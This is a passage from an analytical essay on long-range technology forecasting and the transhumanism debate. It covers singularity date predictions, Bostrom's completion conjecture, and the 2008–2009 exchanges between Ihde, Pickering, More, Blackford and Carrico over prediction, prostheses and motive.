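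The last criticism greatly changes the forecast. Something that doubles every two years grows about a millionfold between 2005 and 2045, while something that doubles every twenty years grows only fourfold. A world four times as rich would be welcome, but it would not be a singularity. Kurzweil could reply that the growth rate may jump, as it did with farming and with industry. The economist Robin Hanson has based a forecast on those jumps.

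The dates moved as the years passed:

| Forecaster and year | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Machine that designs better machines | 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 |
| Moravec, 1989 | Desktop computer as powerful as a brain | About 2030 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap computer as powerful as a brain | 2020s |
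| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 |

In a footnote, Bostrom calculates that the expected date of the singularity had receded by roughly one year per year since 1965. This alone is a good reason to distrust the predicted dates, but a weaker reason to doubt that the singularity will happen, because a series of predicted dates that proved too early would look the same in either case.

Moravec's forecasts of a machine with the power of a brain failed when they needed a few officials to make one large decision, and became stable once they depended on the purchases of millions of people. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he had seen that there would be no such programme, and he changed the estimate to twenty years with the kind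 of effort that went into weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he no longer expected a government to pay, so he calculated when ordinary buyers could afford the hardware and arrived at 2020 or 2030. He later raised his estimate of the brain's power tenfold, but prices had started falling faster, so the date stayed at about 2030.

### Bostrom's defence of long-range prediction

Bostrom's opponents questioned the need for prediction itself, as well as particular dates. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing about nanotechnology, had called predictability "irrelevant". They thought people could prepare for the future by learning from experience, watching the present closely and building institutions that adapt.

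Bostrom replies that people who rely on past experience are predicting that its lessons will still apply, and that people who want adaptable institutions have to predict which ones will adapt well. He is right, but these predictions are modest. Predicting more floods, as a town does when it builds a flood wall, doesn't show that anyone can foresee superintelligence.

He next argues that predictability comes in degrees. Someone who can rule out a single scenario, or show that one set of probabilities is less reasonable than another, knows something about the future. Predictability also does not always fall as forecasts reach further into the future. An observer may not know where a traveller will be after one hour, but may know that she will have arrived after five.

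The example is a little too convenient, because the traveller has chosen a destination and will stop when she gets there, whereas humanity has not chosen one. It applies best to states that are hard to leave. The clearest is extinction, which is permanent, so its cumulative probability can only grow over time.

Bostrom then sorts the long-term possibilities into four families.

- **Extinction.** Humans die out and leave no successors.
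- **Recurrent collapse.** Civilisation falls and recovers, over and over.
- **Plateau.** Technology levels off near the present level, or somewhat above it.
- **Posthumanity.** Bostrom uses the word here for a condition of society, and one large change is enough. His examples include a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, and the near disappearance of psychological suffering. Any change of similar size also counts.

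Bostrom argues that the two middle families, recurrent collapse and plateau, become less likely as the period gets longer. For recurrent collapse to continue, every cycle has to avoid both extinction and a breakthrough to a posthuman state. If each cycle has a 10 percent chance of being the last, the chance that the pattern survives fifty cycles is about half of one percent. Bostrom notes that the pattern could still continue forever if the chance of it ending shrank quickly enough.

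Technology would stay at a plateau only if something kept it from advancing. The laws of physics don't appear to do so. Technical difficulty would do so only if every route to posthumanity had a barrier that nobody could cross in small steps. People might decide to stop, but the decision would have to cover every country and underground laboratory and last for tens of thousands of years. If they enforced it with mind control or total surveillance, the result might itself count as posthuman.

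That leaves extinction and posthumanity as the main long-run candidates. The argument is fairly persuasive, partly because posthumanity is defined so broadly. A trillion people living much as people do now would qualify, and so would Moravec's merged civilisation, so even someone certain that posthumanity was coming would not know whether to look forward to it.

### The technological completion conjecture

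This argument rests on what Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture. According to the conjecture, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where someone pours the sand determines which corners fill first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues.

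For example, if every government stopped funding research on ageing, other scientists would still improve microscopes, computers and gene editing for their own purposes. After a few centuries, slowing ageing might be easy enough for a small private laboratory, in which case the lack of funding would have delayed the capability but not prevented it.

The conjecture leaves open the order in which capabilities arrive, who gets them, and whether anyone uses them. Bostrom limits his version to important basic capabilities, while EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* gives a broader one that covers all capabilities the laws of physics allow.

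Even the limited version makes substantial assumptions, and Bostrom states several of them. Research has to continue, which rules out extinction and permanent stagnation. Every important capability that is possible in principle must be reachable given unlimited time. No capability can depend on a single technology that people could develop but never do. The picture of the box also depends on the box having a fixed size. If inventions create new possibilities, the box grows while the sand pours in, and it may never be full. This weakens the limited version less than it seems to, because a particular corner of the box, such as superintelligence, could still fill up.

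A forecaster also has to know which capabilities are possible. For this, Bostrom relies on what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses physical laws and simulations to study machines that nobody can build yet. This method can sometimes establish that a device is possible, but not when it will be built. The conjecture gives no dates either, so the absence of a capability can't refute it as long as research continues.

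### Ten steps and five routes

A broad forecast can be safer than a detailed one because it requires fewer things to go right. Moravec's path to uploading can be divided into ten steps, beginning with computers continuing to get cheaper, scanners learning to record single neurons, and scientists working out what each type of neuron does. Suppose each step is 80 percent likely once the previous ones have happened. The chance of all ten happening is then 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. Even at 95 percent per step, it is only 60 percent. A forecaster who predicts just the first three steps, at 80 percent each, has a 51 percent chance of being right.

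So a detailed story can be unlikely even if each part seems reasonable. But its ending may be much more likely, because other stories can end the same way. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, and Bostrom added a fifth, uploading. If each route has a 20 percent chance of success and the routes are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. Although each route will probably fail, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67 percent.

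The real routes are not independent, because they all rely on computer hardware. Three of Vinge's four depend on it directly, and in a printed version of the essay Vinge adds that the biological route depends on it indirectly. Uploading also depends on it. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that hardware progress stalls and blocks every route, and that otherwise each route has an independent 40 percent chance of success. Each route still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 67 to about 46 percent. If all five succeed or fail together, that chance is 20 percent, the same as for a single route.

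A nuclear war or a strict worldwide ban could block all five routes at once. A forecaster's mistake can also skew several estimates together. Someone who wrongly believes that a computer can have a mind will be too optimistic about AI, networks and uploading. But dependence between the routes could also raise the total above 67 percent. If researchers leave a failed project and join its rivals, one route's failure makes the others more likely to succeed.

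The five routes also lead to different outcomes. A world run by machines and a world of cleverer humans both contain superhuman intelligence, but most people would care a great deal which one they got. Describing the outcome more vaguely lets a forecaster count more routes, which makes the forecast more likely to come true but less useful.

All this weakens Bostrom's claim that barriers are unlikely to block every technology that could lead to posthumanity. The claim is strongest if each technology faces a separate barrier. He considers some shared barriers, including limits on how complex a society can become and a global decision to stop research. His best answer is that a shared barrier would have to be permanent to keep humanity on a plateau. That doesn't help Kurzweil, because a fifty-year stall in chip making could block all five routes until well after 2045, even though it would hardly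 matter to someone asking about the year 12,000.

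## The dispute over prediction and prostheses, 2008–2009

In June 2008 the online magazine *The Global Spiral* published six articles criticising transhumanism. According to the philosopher Russell Blackford's *The transhumanists strike back* (2009), the transhumanist designer Natasha Vita-More then contacted the editors, who agreed to a further issue in which ten sympathetic writers would answer particular articles. Several of these writers defended transhumanism by saying that it had never depended on prediction, whereas Bostrom had defended long-range prediction against people who thought it unnecessary.

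Two of the critics, Ihde and Pickering, argued from the history of technology and science. Their opponents accepted much of that history but denied that it counted against their own position.

### Four idols

Ihde modeled his list of "idols" on Francis Bacon's, which in 1620 named four habits of thought that keep people from knowledge. Ihde's four are Paradise, Intelligent Design, the Cyborg and Prediction.

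The idol of Paradise is the wish for technology that works like magic, giving people exactly what they want without drawbacks. Ihde thinks the wishes are ancient and only their form changes. People who live among animals imagine turning into a dragon or a spider, while people who live among machines imagine an exoskeleton. The cape of invisibility becomes an electronic shield. This is a mild version of the parochialism charge, since the latest form of an old wish may still be achievable. His example of magical thinking is the promise of almost free nuclear power, which left out the cost of backup safety systems, security and waste storage.

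Ihde uses "Intelligent Design" to mean overconfidence in planning, as if an inventor could work out a result in advance and impose it on passive material. He thinks inventions come from what Pickering calls a "dance of agency", in which people try something, the material resists, and they adjust. Human-powered flight is one of Ihde's examples. In 1979 a trained cyclist pedalled the *Gossamer Albatross* across the English Channel. This fulfilled the old dream, but only in ideal conditions and with a large, slow propeller, and by then passenger planes already flew across the Channel.

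### What a prosthesis gives and takes away

Ihde's best evidence concerns the Cyborg, the imagined hybrid of human and machine. Carrico's claim that all culture is prosthetic covers far more than Ihde's examples, most of which are devices that people wear or carry. Some are very old, such as the wooden teeth and detachable limbs that archaeologists have found on mummies.

A blind man with a cane feels the pavement at the cane's tip and pays little attention to the handle. Ihde calls this an embodiment relation, because the man experiences the world through the device, and says the cane becomes partly "transparent". The device also magnifies some parts of experience and reduces others. The wearer of an artificial leg can't feel the heat of a sunlit pavement through it, but may notice slipperiness or rough ground more than before.

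Simple devices can come close to full transparency. People with a crowned tooth, for example, rarely know which tooth it is. But Ihde still struggled with background noise at dinner parties, even with advanced digital hearing aids that had noise-suppressing programs, and music no longer sounded the way he remembered it. He had also noted that artificial hips and knees wear out.

Some designers of prostheses have stopped trying to imitate the missing body part. Aimee Mullins, whose lower legs were amputated when she was a year old, learned to use spring-like legs, as did the South African sprinter Oscar Pistorius. These legs give their users a particular kind of extra speed rather than restoring what a human leg does, and some officials feared that this speed would give Pistorius an unfair advantage.

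Ihde concludes that pictures of a perfect merger leave out the trade-offs. Prostheses are made of materials with their own properties, which always bring the user some disadvantage. People who dream of merging want the power of a telescope without noticing the telescope. Ihde regards this as a contradictory wish both to have the power and to be it.

More answered with the example of a vaccine. A vaccine comes from outside, changes the immune system and becomes part of the person, who both has the enhancement and is enhanced. That seems right, so the idea of a technology that disappears into its user is not contradictory. Ihde's generalisation about devices that people sense or move with is still strong, and it gives a patient good reason to ask what a neural implant will take away.

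Ihde's argument about prostheses gives much less reason to doubt forecasts of superintelligence. Nobody would wear Good's ultraintelligent machine, so it wouldn't need to feel like part of the body. The argument applies better to uploading. Ihde asks which parts of a mind the computer would receive, and whether an uploaded Moravec would keep his flaws forever. But Moravec expected uploaded people to trade memories and alter themselves, so in his forecast their flaws wouldn't have to be permanent.

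### Predicting what nobody can predict

If technologies always surprise their designers, it seems pointless to ask anyone to foresee their effects. Ihde (1999), in *Technology and Prognostic Predicaments*, had called this an antinomy, a conflict between two claims that both seem correct. Technologies are unpredictable, yet somebody has to assess them before they are in use, while they can still be changed. Rosenberger (2010), in *Deflating the overblown accounts of technology*, describes the forecasting in this antinomy as a duty of designers and the philosophers who work with them.

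Ihde argues that technologies are unpredictable, first because none has a single use. A hammer can drive nails, hold down papers or kill someone, whatever its maker intended. He calls this property multistability, and he calls the belief that a technology's design determines its use the "designer fallacy". Inventors meant the typewriter to help people with poor sight and the telephone to serve as a kind of hearing aid, but offices adopted both.

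He also points to the record of side effects. Early X-ray images could require exposures of 70 minutes, and doctors used long exposures to treat acne. By 1911 they had documented burns, cancers and deaths. At a dinner during a 1920 meeting of radiologists, almost everyone at the table was missing at least one hand.

Multistability has limits. Lenses led to both the microscope and the telescope, but they could not by themselves have led to radio astronomy, because they work only with light. Ihde calls such paths partially determined. Someone in 1620 could therefore have predicted that better lenses would reveal smaller and more distant things, without knowing what those things were. His theory allows such coarse-grained forecasts.

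He recommended avoiding utopian and dystopian conclusions, investigating any harm as soon as it appears, developing several alternatives at once, and testing new devices on non-experts. Early investigation would have helped the radiologists. Skin burns appeared quickly, and people knew that lead stopped the rays, but technicians waited a long time for shields.

This advice is general historical reasoning made usable. Ihde admits that people can learn from it what sort of thing to expect but not the particulars, and he considers this problem "no worse, or better" than in any other kind of forecasting. Critics of endpoint forecasts usually make a stronger claim.

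### Pickering on freezing and narrowing

Pickering worried more that one forecast might come true than that others would fail. That forecast was "cybernetic immortality", the hope of living on as a mind in a computer, which he considered the outer limit of transhumanist thought. He argued that if engineers preserved only the conscious, reasoning mind, they would make one period's idea of humanity permanent, which he called "a freezing and a narrowing of the human form".

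His alternative relies on emergence, by which he means that new things keep appearing in the world as people deal with it. People act, the world responds in ways they didn't expect, and this changes them. So nobody can list everything a human being might become, because each experiment can add to the list.

He found examples among the British cyberneticians, who built models of how brains adapt after the Second World War. In 1945 Grey Walter and his colleagues discovered that people who faced a flickering strobe light with their eyes closed saw moving coloured patterns, and sometimes whole scenes like waking dreams. They could discover this only by experiment, however much they reflected on the nature of the mind.

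Two others, Stafford Beer and Gordon Pask, imagined training a pond to run a factory. A human manager would reinforce the responses he approved of until the pond performed acceptably, then leave. Pickering observes that the manager's skill would live on in the pond. This too is a kind of immortality, but it is unlikely to occur to anyone who thinks a person is essentially a conscious mind.

Pickering recommended Olaf Stapledon's 1930 novel *Last and First Men* as a picture of a future with no fixed end. Over millions of years, Stapledon's humans take control of their own evolution. At one stage they grow wings, which change how they feel and how they live together. Pickering thought it sad that people could imagine such things before biotechnology existed but now dreamed of uploading instead. He returned to the subject of open-ended experiment in a 2025 essay.

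A difficulty with open-ended experiment is that some experiments can't be undone. One that removed people's curiosity would bring about the freezing that Pickering fears. Avoiding such experiments requires some idea of where they lead, so even he needs some prediction.

### The replies to Pickering

Michael LaTorra, who sat on the board of the World Transhumanist Association, complained in *H+: Transhumanism* (2009) that Pickering had mistaken uploading for the whole movement. Many transhumanists wanted long-lived bodies with implants. Pickering had admitted knowing almost nothing about transhumanism before he was invited to speak, and LaTorra found only one secondary source on it in Pickering's paper. LaTorra also argued that uploading would copy a process rather than move a consciousness into a machine, much as copying a file leaves one version on each computer.

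Pickering had also written that transhumanists would like to engineer meditation and other altered states out of existence. LaTorra, an ordained Zen priest, offered himself as a counterexample.

Blackford had made a similar complaint in a July 2008 blog post, *Pickering on "transhumanism"*. He compared Pickering to someone who refutes the feminist writer Andrea Dworkin and then claims to have defeated feminism. Blackford doubted that uploading was feasible any time soon, but he knew of no transhumanist who wanted to upload only the rational mind. Advocates of uploading hoped to copy the entire personality, including unconscious drives. He added that transhumanists did imagine wings and new senses, and that Pickering ought to have been their ally.

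LaTorra and Blackford are right that Pickering described the movement badly, but they don't fully answer his worry. Anyone copying a whole personality has to decide which features of a brain and body belong to it. If the engineers leave out hormones because their theory of the mind doesn't include them, the copy will be narrow even if they meant to be inclusive.

### Trite truths and perpetual progress

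Blackford agreed with most of what Ihde said about technology. In a 2008 response published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he summarized it in four points: advances involve trade-offs, they find unexpected uses, implants have drawbacks, and predictions about future technologies are unreliable. He objected mainly to the hostile vocabulary of idols and "technofantasy". In *Trite Truths About Technology* (2009), his contribution to the reply issue, he said transhumanists seldom state these points because everyone knows them.

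Blackford argued that none of the four points makes enhancement futile, just as people's inability to match the grace of birds was no reason to give up on aeroplanes. He conceded that readers should be very sceptical of highly specific predictions, especially those with short timelines. This is a substantial concession if applied to Kurzweil, but it doesn't weaken Blackford's own position, because he was defending only the view that enhancement is desirable within limits.

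In another 2008 commentary for the institute, he also turned the point against people who want to ban new technologies, noting that they too assume they know how people will use those technologies. Anyone who appeals to unexpected uses has to accept that some of them may be welcome.

More denied that transhumanists worship Paradise, with the possible exception of some believers in the singularity, who expected superhuman intelligence to transform the world almost instantly. He had coined "extropia" as an alternative to utopia. It described perpetual progress, in which people keep improving themselves and their surroundings while the goal always stays distant. He attributed the promise of nearly free nuclear power to Lewis Strauss, who promoted nuclear fission and was not a transhumanist. More said that transhumanists wrote constantly about dangers such as runaway nanotechnology, which he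 thought they did more than necessary.

More and Pickering agree that there is no final state, since perpetual progress has none. They differ over the standard that progress requires. More wants people to improve by their own standards, whereas Pickering is interested in experiments that might change those standards.

More's claim that transhumanism shapes futures and does not predict specific ones is harder to accept, because his essay contains predictions. He expects implants, medical nanotechnology and other advances to make human chromosomes almost vestigial to people's identity. He also quotes his earlier statement that humans will finally integrate intelligent technology into themselves in a "posthuman synthesis". These forecasts are broad and undated, but they describe where he expects technology to go. He adds that Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts of particular trends had gone rather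 well so far, but he does not score their accuracy.

### Four levels of uncertainty

More's most constructive reply was that the right way to think about the future depends on how uncertain it is. He distinguished four levels of uncertainty, drawing on the business strategist Hugh Courtney.

| Uncertainty | Possible futures | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | One | Net present value |
| Moderate | Several distinct ones | Scenario planning, game theory, decision trees that value options |
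| High | A range | The same, plus models of system dynamics |
| Highest | No known bounds | Analogies, reference cases, resilient strategies |

A landlord with a reliable tenant and a ten-year lease faces the lowest level of uncertainty. He can calculate the net present value by adding up the rent, discounting the later payments and subtracting his costs. A drug company awaiting a regulator's decision has two main futures to plan for, and might pay now for an option to rent a larger factory if the drug is approved. The owner of a fishing fleet faces a range of outcomes, and could use a model in which catches, fish stocks and prices affect one another.

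When nobody can list the possible outcomes, More recommends looking at similar cases and choosing plans that would still work if something unexpected happened. Ihde was already doing roughly this with X-rays and hearing aids. More never says which level of uncertainty the posthuman future belongs to, but if technology is open-ended in the sense the critics claim, it belongs to the highest level, where More's methods and Ihde's are nearly the same.

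Bostrom's four families of long-run outcomes treat the distant future more like the drug company's problem. Much of the dispute between forecasters and critics could therefore be about the level of detail at which the future is described. People who plan for a short list of futures may be ruined by one that wasn't on it, but insisting that anything could happen means ignoring what is known.

More also criticized his colleagues for what he called technocentrism. He thought too many of them came from computing and physics, and that even Kurzweil paid too little attention to the social sciences, a point the two had debated in 2002. Ihde could have used this criticism, since what people do with a new device depends partly on their laws, jobs and habits.

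### A third of 1,500 predictions

Ihde listed some famous predictions to show that predictions usually fail. He quoted Lord Kelvin, who said in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible, and Ken Olsen of the computer maker Digital Equipment, who saw no reason in 1977 for anyone to want a computer at home. Both men expected too little of technology, so their mistakes are odd evidence against people who expect too much. Ihde also chose his examples for their irony, so they can't show how often forecasters are wrong.

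Ihde also cited a survey from the historian David Nye's *Technology Matters* (2006), which found that fewer than a third of 1,500 predictions made between 1890 and 1940 had come true. When he mentioned this in *Nature*, critics told him that a third was pretty good. Ihde replied that the forecasters had done worse than a penny toss, which gives 50 percent.

More saw the error. A coin has only two sides, but a technology can develop in countless ways, so a random guess about it will be right much less than half the time. If a forecaster in 1900 had to pick which of ten rival engines most cars would use in 1940, a random guess would have a 10 percent chance of being right. A forecaster who was right a third of the time on such questions would do more than three times as well as chance.

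Many predictions have a yes-or-no form, such as "somebody will sell a flying car by 1940", but the two answers need not be equally likely. If 5 percent of the devices that people proposed around 1900 were on sale by 1940, someone who picked 1,500 proposals at random would get about 75 right. Almost 500 correct predictions would be more than six times as many. Flipping a penny would be a fair comparison only if about half of all proposals came true.

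Ihde's reading also has the strange consequence that if fewer than a third of a set of yes-or-no predictions are right, anyone can be right more than two-thirds of the time by reversing them all. The reversed predictions would include "nobody will sell a flying car by 1940", which is true but of little use to a car maker.

The right baseline depends on the question, so no single figure suits all 1,500 predictions. A prediction that farmers will still grow wheat in 1940 should have a very high baseline. The fairest test is to see whether the forecasters beat a simple rule applied to the same questions at the same date, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the present trend will continue. Such rules can be hard to beat. Clemson University's *Is specific technological progress predictable?*, a set of lecture notes on Nye's book, describes a Harvard professor in the 1970s who outdid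 the weather bureau by predicting each day that the weather would be the same as the day before.

Without a baseline, "under a third" can't show whether the forecasters had any skill. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reviews other studies that found success rates from 14 percent to about 80 percent.

Judging by the matching dates and subject, the survey is probably Wise (1976), *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*. Wise compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened and reports that less than half had come true or were coming true. This is consistent with Ihde's figure of "under a third" if his figure leaves out predictions still in progress.

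Wise's comparisons between kinds of prediction are more informative than the overall rate. Predictions that things would stay the same did not differ significantly in accuracy from predictions of change. Expertise in the particular field made no difference. Predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technological changes themselves.

Ihde had said that the survey covered only which technologies people would invent, not their uses or consequences. If Wise's study is the source, Ihde was mistaken and had better evidence than he realised. The finding about effects supports his view of X-rays and telephones, as well as MacIntyre's argument that consequences are harder to foresee than inventions. The finding about the status quo gives sceptics less support, since predictions that things would stay the same were no more reliable than predictions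 of change.

### Robots and a chess computer

To illustrate the limits of human design, Ihde wrote in 2008 that no robot yet moved as gracefully as an insect, let alone played tennis like a person, and that beetles coped better than robots with rough ground. Most of these claims are now out of date. Four-legged robots walk over rubble and up mountain paths. Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas did a backflip in 2017, and in 2024 a robot arm from Google DeepMind won 13 of its 29 table tennis matches against people. Insects outperformed robots of their own size for longer. A bee-sized robot that engineers at Harvard flew in 2013 needed a wire to supply its power.

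Ihde's explanation has held up better than his examples. Many of the walking robots learned by trial and error in simulation, adjusting to falls and slippery surfaces, without a designer working out each movement in advance. This process is fairly close to a dance of agency, although the robot does most of the adapting.

Ihde's remarks on chess have aged worse. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue, which Ihde calls "Big Blue", beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Ihde called this a "presumed defeat" and argued that Kasparov had really lost to a collective of people and machine, because programmers had written the software and adjusted it between games. In 2008 this was still a reasonable description only if the collective mattered to the result. In 1999 Ihde had treated Deep Blue as a surprise, writing that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose critique of AI he admired, had in effect predicted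 that nobody could develop it.

A chess program on an ordinary phone can now beat the world champion with no programmer present. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules, learned chess by playing against itself and defeated one of the strongest conventional programs. People wrote AlphaZero, so a collective still exists, but its human members don't need to be good at chess.

Ihde had hoped to show that machines change human work without replacing humans. In his other example, one man with heavy machinery cleared trees on Ihde's land in Vermont in days or weeks, a job that would once have taken a gang with horses and two-man saws about a month. A human still did the work, but the machinery had replaced the rest of the gang.

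## The charge that predictions close off the future, 2005–2013

Ihde and Pickering objected mainly that transhumanists misunderstood tools and minds. Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the greater danger was political. He argued that people who commit themselves to one predicted future stop noticing how much they and others can still decide. He developed this argument on his blog, Amor Mundi, and as a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom had co-founded. In 2013 he brought his arguments together in the essay where he claims that all culture is prosthetic.

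### Technologies without "technology"

Carrico denies that "technology" in general exists. He sees only particular tools and techniques, which people are always inventing, selling, regulating, repairing, misusing or throwing away. Some lines of research speed up for a while, and others stall or disappear. He concludes that nobody can sensibly say that technology as a whole is accelerating.

Carrico's broad sense of prosthesis supports the same conclusion, because it means that humans have been changing themselves in countless ways at once, with no common direction. Each change also has drawbacks. An athlete's training takes years that could have gone to something else, and may ruin the athlete's health. A school that drills pupils for exams may raise their marks but weaken their judgment. Carrico thinks people can measure progress towards a particular end, but they disagree about the ends,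 so nobody can rank all these changes on one scale from less to more enhanced.

This objection works well against Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which treats progress in many fields as a single trend. It is weaker against a forecast about a single capability. For example, I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines doesn't depend on how technology as a whole develops. A process with no overall direction can also produce the same result many times. Evolution has no goal, but eyes evolved independently in dozens of lineages because many animals benefit from seeing.

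Carrico also dismisses trends, which he regards as stories that people construct in hindsight and then mistake for forces. He is right that a trend doesn't make anything happen, but it can still help people forecast, just as a falling barometer helps sailors anticipate storms it doesn't cause.

### Whose future?

In an article reprinted in the P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism*, Carrico holds that "The Future" always belongs to one group at the expense of others. He compares it to a funhouse mirror that enlarges the group's own wishes and fears. He bases futurity on Arendt's idea of natality. In his account, futurity comes from many people sharing the present while knowing different things and wanting incompatible ones, and nobody can describe its results in advance.

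Suppose a city is considering driverless buses. The drivers, the disabled passengers, the taxi firms and the manufacturer all want different things, and what the city gets will depend on how they settle their differences. If a consultant announces that all transport will be driverless by 2040, little seems left to discuss except the timetable. Carrico doesn't think that offering several scenarios solves this problem, because the people already in charge usually choose which scenarios to offer.

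Carrico extends the criticism to some opponents of transhumanism. In *The Abolition of Man*, written during the Second World War, C. S. Lewis feared that a few "Conditioners" would engineer everyone who came after them. Carrico observes that Lewis believed the technologists' boasts despite their many failures. He adds that people who want to ban enhancement in the name of nature are also imposing one group's idea of a proper human body.

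Carrico goes further and claims that forecasts don't help even when they are right. He expects very long lives or superintelligent machines, if they ever arrive, to come through many small disputes over particular research, and he thinks that arguing years ahead about which future is likely won't clarify any of those disputes. This claim is too strong. Engineers who build a sea wall this decade have to plan for a predicted sea level in 2080, and residents can't argue sensibly about the cost without that prediction. Carrico himself accepts that every science involves foresight. His objection works best against forecasts that treat the outcome as settled whatever anyone decides.

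### Three divine attributes

Carrico (2007) argues in *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* that transhumanists' main hopes are the traditional attributes of God described in technical language, and that the substance of each hope comes from some ordinary concern.

| Attribute of God | Transhumanist version | Ordinary concern |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Well-supported knowledge |
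| Omnipotence | Superlongevity | Healthcare that people freely choose |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Wealth held in common |

Theologians have always found it hard to reconcile God's omnipotence, omniscience and goodness. If God can do anything, it is hard to see how God can already know what will happen, and if God is also good, it is hard to explain why there is so much suffering. Carrico infers that a godlike humanity would run into the same contradictions. Posthuman beings would still be finite and would still need one another.

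That is a reasonable argument against unlimited powers, but most forecasters predict limited ones. A machine could outdo every human at almost everything without knowing everything, and a person could live for 500 years and then die. The match between benevolence and abundance also looks forced, because having plenty of goods is different from wishing others well.

A commenter signing as "Utilitarian" replied to Carrico at length under Amor Mundi's *The Superlative Summary* (2007). Utilitarian agreed that literal immortality and an economy without scarcity were extremely unlikely, and that many transhumanists were too confident about dates. But Utilitarian thought that a likeness to religion didn't show whether the predictions were true. People have much the same motives for taking homeopathic remedies and antibiotics, so anyone who wants to know which work has to look at the evidence.

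### A dilemma for Anissimov

The transhumanist blogger Michael Anissimov adopted Carrico's mocking list as a summary of what people want and need. In the extract published in Fight Aging!'s *Superlongevity, Superintelligence, Superabundance*, he proposed to extend life by finding the molecular causes of ageing and repairing the damage faster than it builds up. Abundance would come from programmable machines that copy themselves using cheap materials. Superintelligence might take decades or longer. He thought all three were "seemingly inevitable" as long as civilisation kept progressing, and he asked why people shouldn't try.

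Carrico replied on Amor Mundi in August 2009 that if Anissimov merely wanted better medicine, software and manufacturing, almost everybody already agreed with him, and nobody needed a movement to say so. If he wanted something beyond that, his goals were articles of faith that had no support from scientific consensus and gave nobody anything to do. Hearing that medicine will someday deliver thousand-year lives doesn't help a researcher working on a particular disease. Carrico thought people recited such goals mainly to show which group they belonged to.

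The history of smallpox suggests that the dilemma leaves out goals like eradication, which went well beyond ordinary treatment but wasn't an article of faith. A doctor treating a smallpox patient had no use for the prediction that the disease would disappear. But after the World Health Organization stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967, the goal changed what people did. Teams searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one, and the last natural case occurred in 1977.

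Carrico could reply that the campaign started with a working vaccine and a way of counting cases. A fairer question for Anissimov might then be what anybody would do differently next year because of the goal. He can answer it for ageing, because biologists can try to repair molecular damage in mice. His account of superintelligence offered much less to work on. His claim of inevitability is also hard to reconcile with his appeal to try, because trying would then mostly change when the outcome arrives.

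Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, was happier to be called religious. Cannon (2008), in *A Non-Superlative Disagreement on Human Finitude*, accused Carrico of having his own faith, in human limits. Cannon said he had experienced both limits and their absence, and neither had been absolute. Cannon (2009), in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, agreed that talk of absolutes was nonsense and did practical harm, but denied that transhumanism needed it. The gods in his theology keep progressing. He also thought religious attitudes keep people going when others would give up, and he bet that something like transhumanism or Mormonism would outlast "eloquent moderation".

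Cannon's position doesn't depend on any forecast, so failed forecasts don't refute it. For the same reason, it gives people who don't share his faith no grounds for expecting a posthuman future.

Giulio Prisco, another transhumanist, defended an actual forecast in 2007. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published Carrico's answer, which quotes Prisco at length. Prisco reasoned that since nothing is supernatural, bodies and minds are machines that engineers can in principle copy and improve. He also assumed that he was the information encoded in his brain. He therefore expected mind uploading to be in use by the end of this century or during the next. Kurzweil expected it much sooner, and other thinkers put it thousands of years away. Prisco did not expect to live to see it, so he signed up for cryonics, believing that any finite chance is better than none.

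Carrico objected that a thing can be natural without being a machine, because a machine is something that somebody designed. Anyone who calls the body a machine has already half assumed that somebody could design a better one. He added that information always exists in some material, which makes it unclear what moving a self into a computer would mean, and that even if people have no souls, freezing them might still destroy whatever a doctor would need to revive them. He is clearly right about cryonics, but his point about information is less decisive, as Moravec's comparison with a retyped sentence suggests.

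### Does a parochial origin make a forecast false?

Some of these arguments are about prediction. If "technology" in general doesn't exist, or the idea of moving a self is confused, certain forecasts are doubtful no matter who makes them. The failure of earlier forecasts is evidence of the same kind.

Carrico writes at least as much about motive, including the fear of death, the comfort of belonging to a group that claims to hold the key to history, and the profits of people who sell predictions. He notes that most transhumanists are white, male, well off and well educated. He also calls them "Robot Cultists". Even a fellow critic of transhumanism, writing for The New Atlantis, thought this unwise. The critic found the comparison with cults mostly wrong and said the phrase made Carrico sound as insular as his targets.

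Motives can explain why people believe a forecast equally well whether it is true or false. Alchemists wanted to turn other metals into gold out of greed. In 1980, physicists at Berkeley turned a minute quantity of bismuth into gold, though doing so cost far more than the gold was worth. The alchemists were wrong about the method and the profits, but their greed was not evidence that the change was impossible.

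A forecaster's opinion is less informative if it comes from bias. Suppose a reader gives some forecast a 20 percent chance of being true. Enthusiasts would endorse it 90 percent of the time whether it was true or false, so their endorsement leaves the reader at 20 percent. A disinterested engineer would endorse it 60 percent of the time if it was true and 10 percent of the time if it was false, so her endorsement raises the chance to 60 percent. Learning that the enthusiasts are biased is therefore a reason to ignore their endorsement, but not to lower the chance below 20 percent.

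Carrico's evidence for parochialism also conflicts with another of his complaints. In Amor Mundi's *Superlative Church* (2007), he objects that the transhumanist vision had barely changed in two decades. Book after book promised strong AI, virtual reality, cryonics, nanotechnology and uploading, while the world changed a great deal. If predictions of the future only reflected the present, these should have changed too. He could answer that the group's own concerns stayed the same. But he also traces those concerns to very old religious hopes, and hopes that people have held in many periods are not a prejudice specific to one group in California.

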